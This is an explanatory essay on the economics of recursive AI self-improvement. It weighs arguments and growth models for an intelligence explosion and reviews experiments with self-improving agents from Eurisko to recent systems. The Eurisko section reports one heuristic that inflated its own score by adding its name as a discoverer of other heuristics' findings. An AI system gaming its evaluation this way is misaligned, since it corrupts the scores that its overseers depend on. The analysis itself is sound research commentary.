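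Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. The comparison describes a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

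In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers could simplify a working brain simulation, train a system on far more text, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these reasons plausible but too weak to support an intelligence explosion. Training on more text has since improved AI a great deal, though over years rather than all at once. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold and begin to improve itself by general reasoning. Thorstad replies that these last two suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion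 will happen.

The most specific argument uses Moore's law. Suppose a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same work, so recalcitrance halves whenever capacity doubles. If the system then takes over its own design, each doubling also doubles the effort. Successive doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and capacity becomes infinite within 36 months.

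Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, because the number of researchers rose 18-fold, and concludes that hardware recalcitrance was increasing. The effort needed for each percentage gain did increase, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each unit. Measured per transistor, it fell by a factor of 64,197, the figure that Guzey and colleagues calculated for productivity. If effort had been constant, it would have fallen by a factor of 1.16 million. After correcting for the growth in effort, each doubling takes about 58% as long as the last instead of 50%, and capacity becomes infinite within 43 months instead of 36.

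Thorstad's other objection, that transistors are not intelligence, is much stronger. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to design ability, as it does to a chess rating. The designers start with an ability of 1 and gain 1 with every doubling, while each doubling takes 15% more work than the last. Progress speeds up until the seventh doubling, which takes a third as long as the first, and then slows. The 23rd doubling takes about as long as the first, and the 41st about six and a half times as long.

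The measured rise in the difficulty of making chips is therefore compatible with either an intelligence explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much design ability increases with computing power.

### What evolution suggests

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its abilities to make minds larger, faster or better designed, and the outcome depends on how much additional ability this produces.

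Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. This continued until each neutron produced more than one new neutron on average. At 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes and would not have levelled off by itself. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how small a difference can separate a process that levels off from one that keeps growing, not to claim that minds behave like uranium.

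The main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Natural selection did not get better at designing brains over time, so if better brains had become exponentially harder to find, each improvement should have taken many times longer than the last. Yet on current dating, the steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took roughly two million years. Humans also achieve far more than four times as much as chimpanzees, with only about four times the brain volume.

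Because the designer stayed the same, this is a cleaner test of difficulty than Moore's law, where the number of researchers and the quality of their tools both changed. But cleverness may have become more useful once our ancestors had tools and language, and stronger selection for it could have hidden a rise in difficulty. Yudkowsky calls the comparison of time intervals "incredibly oversimplified".

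Here too, the result depends on the scale of measurement. Brain volume grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres to 900 and then to 1,350. The two steps are equal in volume, but the first is a gain of 100% and the second a gain of 50%. Measured by what each species achieved, the second step was much larger, though culture accounts for a good deal of that. Evolution is reasonable evidence that difficulty did not rise very steeply on the way to the human level, but it provides much less evidence about what happens above that level.

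### Research by minds that stay the same

Yudkowsky's other main argument extends the 1998 point about Moore's law and engineers' brains to the whole history of technology. People used their discoveries to improve tools and schools and to support larger populations, but never to speed up neurons or redesign the brain, so history may not be a good guide to what self-improving minds would do.

Yudkowsky compares extrapolating from that record with a mistake the economist Robert Lucas identified in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, and some treated this as a stable trade-off. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relationship changed. Moore's law might likewise change if the researchers did. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours could do about 2,400 years of thinking,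 the span from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing, in about 21 hours. Such minds would be unlikely to need another 18 months of thought to design their next chip, though building a factory might still take that long.

Hanson prefers to extrapolate from measured trends and distrusts new abstractions, such as an underlying difficulty curve that nobody has observed. Yudkowsky answers that people who reason from past trends choose different ones. Hanson compares the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares it to Moore's law, and they get different forecasts.

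Counting researchers may also exaggerate how much harder research has become. Yudkowsky thinks that adding minds helps less than making them larger or faster, and that improving their design helps most, since no number of chimpanzees could replace one scientist. If useful work grew only as the square root of the number of researchers, 18 times as many people would do about 4.2 times as much. Each doubling of transistors would then have been about 7% harder than the last, not 15%. The output of a laboratory that ran thousands of identical AI researchers would also grow only as the square root of their number.

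Even so, a large enough increase in research effort can outweigh rising difficulty for a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This could happen even if ideas kept getting harder to find and no machine designed one smarter than itself.

Thorstad is right that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, and Yudkowsky is right that the speed of progress also depends on who is working on it. Combining these points requires knowing how much more a better researcher can do. The closest evidence is a long-term study of mathematically gifted young people that Guzey and colleagues cite. By their account, those in the top 0.25% of ability were about six times as likely to obtain a patent later as those between the top 0.75% and the top 1%. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the quality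 of researchers matters more than their number, although the most gifted may also have had better teachers and jobs. The study also doesn't show whether better researchers can produce researchers better than themselves, because none of the patents was for that.

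## How feedback and rising difficulty together set the speed

Economists put the difficulty of a problem and the ability of the researchers into a single growth equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, capability rises at a constant rate. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate, which gives exponential growth. If r is 2, doubling capability quadruples the rate. The table shows capability over time when A starts at 1 and k is 1.

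| Time | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

When r is 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit in before time 1. Any r above 1 also gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, though with r at 1.1 they take until time 10. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. An exponential curve can describe a population's early growth well even though the population later levels off, and a curve that heads for infinity might likewise fit part of an intelligence explosion.

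The earlier calculation for designers with no time limit also fits this equation. If the work grows with the square of the successor's intelligence, r is 0, and if it grows with the cube, r is −1.

### Jones's equation with machines as the researchers

The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for technological progress:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

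Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, the same research always adds the same amount to A, so the percentage gain halves each time A doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, percentage growth keeps slowing. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the number of people had too. If AI systems did all the research, though, better technology would itself supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

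dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A multiplies the research done by 2^λ and the difficulty of the next percentage gain by 2^β. The percentage growth rate rises if λ is larger than β.

This model includes growth in the number of researchers but not in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

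Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also uses r, but for the ratio λ/β. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Both versions of r exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it.

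| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | λ/β | 1 + λ − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | 1.42 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the last row the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If λ/β is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in ten months, before the slowdown became severe.

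### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate λ/β by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in human research effort. Forethought reports estimates by Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

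*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1.

Paper counts are a crude measure. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work to which residual connections, which language models rely on, owe a lot. So Ho and Whitfill also used figures from OpenAI, whose computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. With compute weighted at two-thirds, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed software efficiency grew threefold a year, which makes λ/β about 0.96. *The Economics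 of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses similar figures and settles on 1.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of yearly efficiency gains. The same OpenAI inputs would give a ratio of 1.6 with the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and 2.0 with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. The 2.0 is probably too high, because the tenfold figure includes gains from better data, while the inputs leave out what companies spent to get that data.

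In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast progress would accelerate if the estimates from paper counts were right. Those estimates averaged 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months.

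The λ of 1.40 is odd. Jones's λ is supposed to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, but a value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate at all.

Chan and colleagues discuss other problems with the data. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so the estimates may be too high because some of the gains credited to research came from larger training runs. Two omissions have the opposite effect and make most estimates too low. These estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace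 a brilliant one.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation would apply if automation multiplied the number of researchers by thousands. It was meant for economies in which that number grows by a few per cent a year. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time.

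The estimates make accelerating software progress plausible but don't establish it, because they fall on both sides of the threshold of 1 and all assume that AI labour can substitute for every other research input.

### Whether experiments would hold research back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems of that ability needed no more computing power than today's. But automating the researchers would not give the company any more chips for experiments.

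Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and labour for the rest. If those shares reflect how much each contributes, ten times as much labour with the same compute would produce only 2.2 times as much effective research. This would cut the returns to a third of their original value, so a λ/β of 1.9 would become 0.63. All their estimates of λ/β would then fall below 1.

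That calculation assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, though less and less effectively. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for having fewer experiments fairly easily, perhaps by designing each one more carefully. When it is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what an explosion driven by software alone would require in each case, with compute held fixed.

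| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily replace each other (σ above 1) | λ greater than β |
| Intermediate case (σ = 1) | λ times labour's share greater than β |
| Mostly needed together (σ below 1) | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

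The estimates of σ use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the first model estimates σ from how far the companies shifted towards using more compute per employee. The result is 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

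Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. In the second model, that assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, the quantity whose effect they wanted to measure.

Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Scaling laws are a good sign, since researchers use them to predict the performance of large models from small ones. But the mistaken advice of 2020 about model size came partly from small test models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is also much bigger at large scale, so a laboratory that ran only small experiments might have underrated the Transformer.

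Even if compute eventually holds research back, research could speed up a lot first. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, enough to fit a year's progress into 12 days. The maximum speed-up is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, it rises from 2 times when σ is 0.5 to about 1,000 times when σ is 0.91.

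At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software explosion. It also implies that the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, the paper projects that AI will manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

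Recent progress doesn't fit that model well. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024, though Epoch AI's estimate of the acceleration is smaller. If compute were the only input, its growth rate would have had to more than double too. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown only about 3.3-fold a year, according to a figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, although individual companies may have grown faster. Compute clearly matters, but it is unlikely to be the only limit on research.

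### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Human labour could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI does its own tasks faster, while more capable AI takes over some of the tasks that only people could do before. In this model, efficiency alone can't remove the bottleneck, because the research can't finish until people have done their tasks. The model deliberately leaves out compute bottlenecks.

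Progress may also come in spurts if AI is better at improving some parts of the technology than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a thousandth, the total falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

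Like the Transformer, new algorithms might also bring little benefit without more training compute. The same paper describes an extreme case in which the size of a company's training runs caps the benefit it can get from better algorithms.

The paper combines these effects in a test that companies could apply to their own models. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If the return to research is 1, as the paper assumes, that rise must increase research effort by more than 1% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Each full point on the index must then raise research effort by more than about 15%. A rough calculation from reported speed-ups suggests that each point has raised it by about 9% so far.

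That comparison is only partly reassuring because it assumes a return to research of 1. If the return were 2, the threshold would be about 8%, and the feedback, at 9%, would already be strong enough. However, the 9% comes from engineers' own reports, which very likely exaggerate the benefit, according to the paper.

Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which would ease the compute bottleneck. This feedback is slower than feedback through software alone, because chips, data centres and power supplies take time to build. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

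### Why the length of each round matters

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, but real feedback comes in rounds. A model helps design its successor, but the company has to train and test that successor before it can help design the next one. Ord shows that this makes infinite growth much harder to achieve.

Suppose r is 2 and each round lasts one unit of time and adds A² to capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite after every round. In the continuous version, capability becomes infinite at time 1, when the version with rounds has reached 2.

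Generation time is the time one round takes. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

Ray Solomonoff, who devised the ideal method of prediction, gave an example in 1985 similar to Bostrom's later argument from Moore's law. In his example, computer speeds double every two years until AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of making them faster. Each doubling then halves the time needed for the next, so the doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and speed would become infinite within four years.

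The size of each gain has surprisingly little effect on whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit. Capability then never becomes infinite in a finite time, even if every round multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, all the rounds together take about 101 years. Capability would then become infinite in that time even if the nth round added only 1/n to it.

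In practice, generation times can't shrink to nothing. Suppose each new generation of chips in Solomonoff's example takes at least three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

The minimum time depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades, and a better main training run would take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those improvements would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more. Companies might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model or by using better algorithms to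 train faster, but nobody knows how much time this could save.

Doubling time can fall even if generations don't get shorter. If every generation takes a year and capability grows twofold in the first, fourfold in the second and 16-fold in the third, the average doubling time drops from 12 months to six and then three. But there is still only one generation a year, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time.

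Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating improvements like infections. The model's reproduction number compares how much an improvement raises research productivity with how much productivity falls as research gets harder. If it is above 1, the effects of improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an improvement's effect can at most double every six months, however much research a company does in each cycle.

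Fast progress doesn't show that the reproduction number is above 1, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Self-amplification could also be strong but temporary, because the number will fall below 1 if research gets too hard for the feedback to make up for it.

The reproduction number can also be above 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement at either one leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement there and 0.6 times as much at the other. Neither could keep the process going alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2.

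Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably go through several phases. Growth would accelerate as AI took over more of the work and generation times fell. Once those times could fall no further, growth might become exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, and it would slow as capability approached some limit. Growth would then normally be faster than exponential for a time without ever reaching infinity. The usual equation can't represent this, because with a fixed r any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

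### Why the usual equation has no plateau

The equation dA/dt = kA^r can't produce a plateau either, whatever the value of r. The growth rate is above zero at every level of capability, so capability eventually passes every level. If r is −1, for example, capability that starts at 1 reaches 10 after about 50 units of time and 100 after about 5,000. Growth slows severely but has no ceiling. An economist who fits this equation to data is assuming there is no plateau, so a good fit is no evidence against one.

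To get a plateau, the equation needs a term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth. The standard example is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the height of the plateau. If K is 1,000, the second term reduces growth by 0.1% when A is 1, by 10% when A is 100 and by half when A is 500. At 1,000 growth stops. Such a term could represent a limit on what any software can do with a given amount of hardware, or the growing difficulty of managing a very complicated system. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the distance to the limits of software among the main quantities in their model, along with the returns to research.

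A plateau may be impossible to detect in advance. If r is again 2 and an extra term will stop growth when capability reaches 1,000, that term slows growth by only one part in ten thousand at a capability of 10, which is far too little to measure. Up to a capability of 10, growth looks as though it is heading for infinity.

Returns that are too weak for an explosion now might also become strong enough later if a new kind of algorithm made ideas easier to find. Whether growth ever becomes infinite depends on the returns at every level of capability, including levels that no system has reached. Ord therefore concludes that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether this will happen without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

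Estimates of λ/β are still useful evidence about the near future. If λ/β is well above 1 and stays there for the next ten doublings, progress will accelerate greatly over that range, whatever happens afterwards. Ord suggests also tracking whether λ/β is rising or falling, and how far companies can shorten their generation times. Most estimates for AI software are close to 1, though, where a small measurement error can switch the prediction between an explosion and a slowdown.

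## What has happened when AI systems improve AI systems

Most estimates of the returns to AI research cover years when people did nearly all the work. Programs that change their own methods provide a more direct test, though on a small scale, and computer scientists have built them since the 1970s. AI companies also use their models to help develop the next ones, and some now publish figures on how much difference this makes.

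### Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with about 100 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied it to how many divisors each number has, it picked out the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. After a run of such discoveries, AM found little more of interest. Lenat thought its heuristics suited sets, where it had begun, and that it needed new ones for the numbers it had found.

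Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could write new heuristics. It stored each heuristic as a record with labelled parts, including the conditions for using it, the action to take and a score for how useful it had been. It stored concepts in the same form, so a heuristic that could modify a concept could also modify another heuristic. If a heuristic often led to poor results, for example, Eurisko could narrow its conditions and try the new version.

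In 1981 the program Eurisko helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat and Eurisko won again in 1982. But Lenat had gone through the program's results each morning and thrown out the bad ideas, and he credited himself with about 60% of the first victory. Lenat also found that one new heuristic had quickly earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

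Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's early success and later decline in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM made discoveries by changing short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics. A small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful one. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions got longer, and a small change usually produced nonsense. Eurisko kept each piece of code short, which helped for a while, but it still depended on a person for knowledge and direction. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

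In this case, design difficulty clearly grew faster than ability. The programs got better at finding good changes, but those changes became rare even faster.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

In recent systems, a language model proposes the changes. It has learned from a vast amount of human code which changes tend to make sense, and this removes much of the difficulty Lenat ran into. These systems usually change the software around the model, such as its tools and memory.

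*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Its system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

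Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on a sample from SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports. The improvements were sensible but modest engineering. The agent learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The underlying model and the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive stayed the same throughout.

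Many of the gains carried over to other models and tests.

| Test | Original agent | Best discovered agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20% | 50% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20% | 24.5% |

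Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agent's new software raised its score on them by 40 points with one model but only 10 with another, so much of the gain depended on the model, which the loop couldn't improve.

In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents had been produced, and the gains tapered off quickly. Both runs used the same model and the same number of rounds, so this is good evidence that self-improvement contributed to the full system's gains. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would have kept improving in a longer run.

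In the original system, each agent followed a hand-written procedure for working out what to change. A follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), made that procedure editable too. The new system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original's. The system also improved at tasks outside programming. Its score for predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 71%. Much of that rise is unimpressive, because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would get about half of them right. On a robotics task, the system's score rose from 0.06 to 0.37, while a version that couldn't change its improvement procedure reached 0.21.

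AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves other programs instead of its own code. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, a fixed test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time.

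AlphaEvolve made an important step in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The saving was small because the step took only about a twentieth of the total time, so even eliminating it would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had helped to train its own successor, but its developers described such gains as moderate and said the feedback took months.

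### Whether a better agent is a better improver

Rising scores don't show that the agents are getting better at improving agents, as Liu and colleagues stress in their November 2026 survey. They cite the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers found that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The system therefore tries to choose agents by the success of their whole line of descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. The developers' finding is a small counterexample to the general rule behind Good's argument, that a more capable system is also a better designer.

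To test an improver, researchers need to give the old and new versions the same starting system and the same budget, and see which achieves more. The *Hyperagents* experiments did this with a task the improvers had never worked on, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original improver typically achieved nothing. One that had developed on paper review and robotics produced much better graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the improver, not from the task-solving agent. It had learned general habits such as keeping a record of what had worked. But the original improver was very basic, so this shows that a poor improver can get better, which is easier than showing that a good one can. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

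*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that started from a stronger system. In it, AIDE² rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. Every version of the agent gets the same budget for each task, so a better score can't come from spending more. In eight days, AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside tests, although an earlier version beat the final one on two of them.

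Five of the seven improvements came in the first half of the run, but that doesn't establish diminishing returns, because records get rarer in any search. If the original agent and the 99 proposals had been random draws from the same distribution, on average about four proposals would have beaten everything before them, with fewer than one of those in the second half. Two further runs accepted two and four proposals. So we can't tell from the number and timing of the improvements whether earlier improvements were helping the system find later ones or improvements were running out.

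Srikanth and colleagues then had one of the improved agents make further improvements. In three runs of 50 steps each, it reached an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent starting from the same point. The improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to be sure, and more runs would have cost too much. The agent had become better at AI research tasks, but it was not measurably better than the engineers' agent at improving AI research agents.

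The clearest evidence about levelling off comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested the MetaRSI system on an open model with 35 billion parameters. Unlike the other systems, MetaRSI can also train the model, though only by a limited amount. It works in rounds, and after each one it can revise its own rules for deciding what to improve next. One round raised the model's average score on four tests by 10.9 points, compared with 6.6 points from changing only the surrounding software and 3.9 from only training the model.

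The improved rules helped. In the second round, the version that had revised its rules gained 7.2 points, against 4.9 for a version that had not. But the gains shrank in both, to 1.4 and 0.7 points respectively by the fifth round. If they kept shrinking at the same rates, all later rounds together would add about 2 points with revised rules and less than 1 point without them.

The improver got better, but not as fast as its task got harder, which is what the plateau objection predicts. However, every round worked on the same base model, so the result may reflect how much anyone can get out of a model of that size. It is weaker evidence about a series in which each generation helps to train a new model from scratch. Nobody outside the large AI companies can afford to run that experiment many times.

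### Eight times as much code

Inside those companies, people and models develop each new system together. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code by May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

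METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI helped them only with code. In a standard economic model, research output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa found that once we know how much more code people produced, the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments.

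| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up in each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, people shift time from coding to other tasks, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speedup would explain the increase.

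Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The true figure could be below 2 if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or if staff produce a lot of code they don't need. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much AI had raised their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. Such answers are unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

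Greater output from researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because research also needs computing power for experiments. The table compares three estimates from 2026. In the last column, the first row gives Anthropic's own figure, and Kwa's row uses weights proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The final figure comes from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

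| Source | Gain in researchers' output | Gain in the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 4 times | Less than 2 times |
| Kwa | 2.5 times | About 1.7 times |
| Greenblatt | 1.6 times | About 1.2 times |

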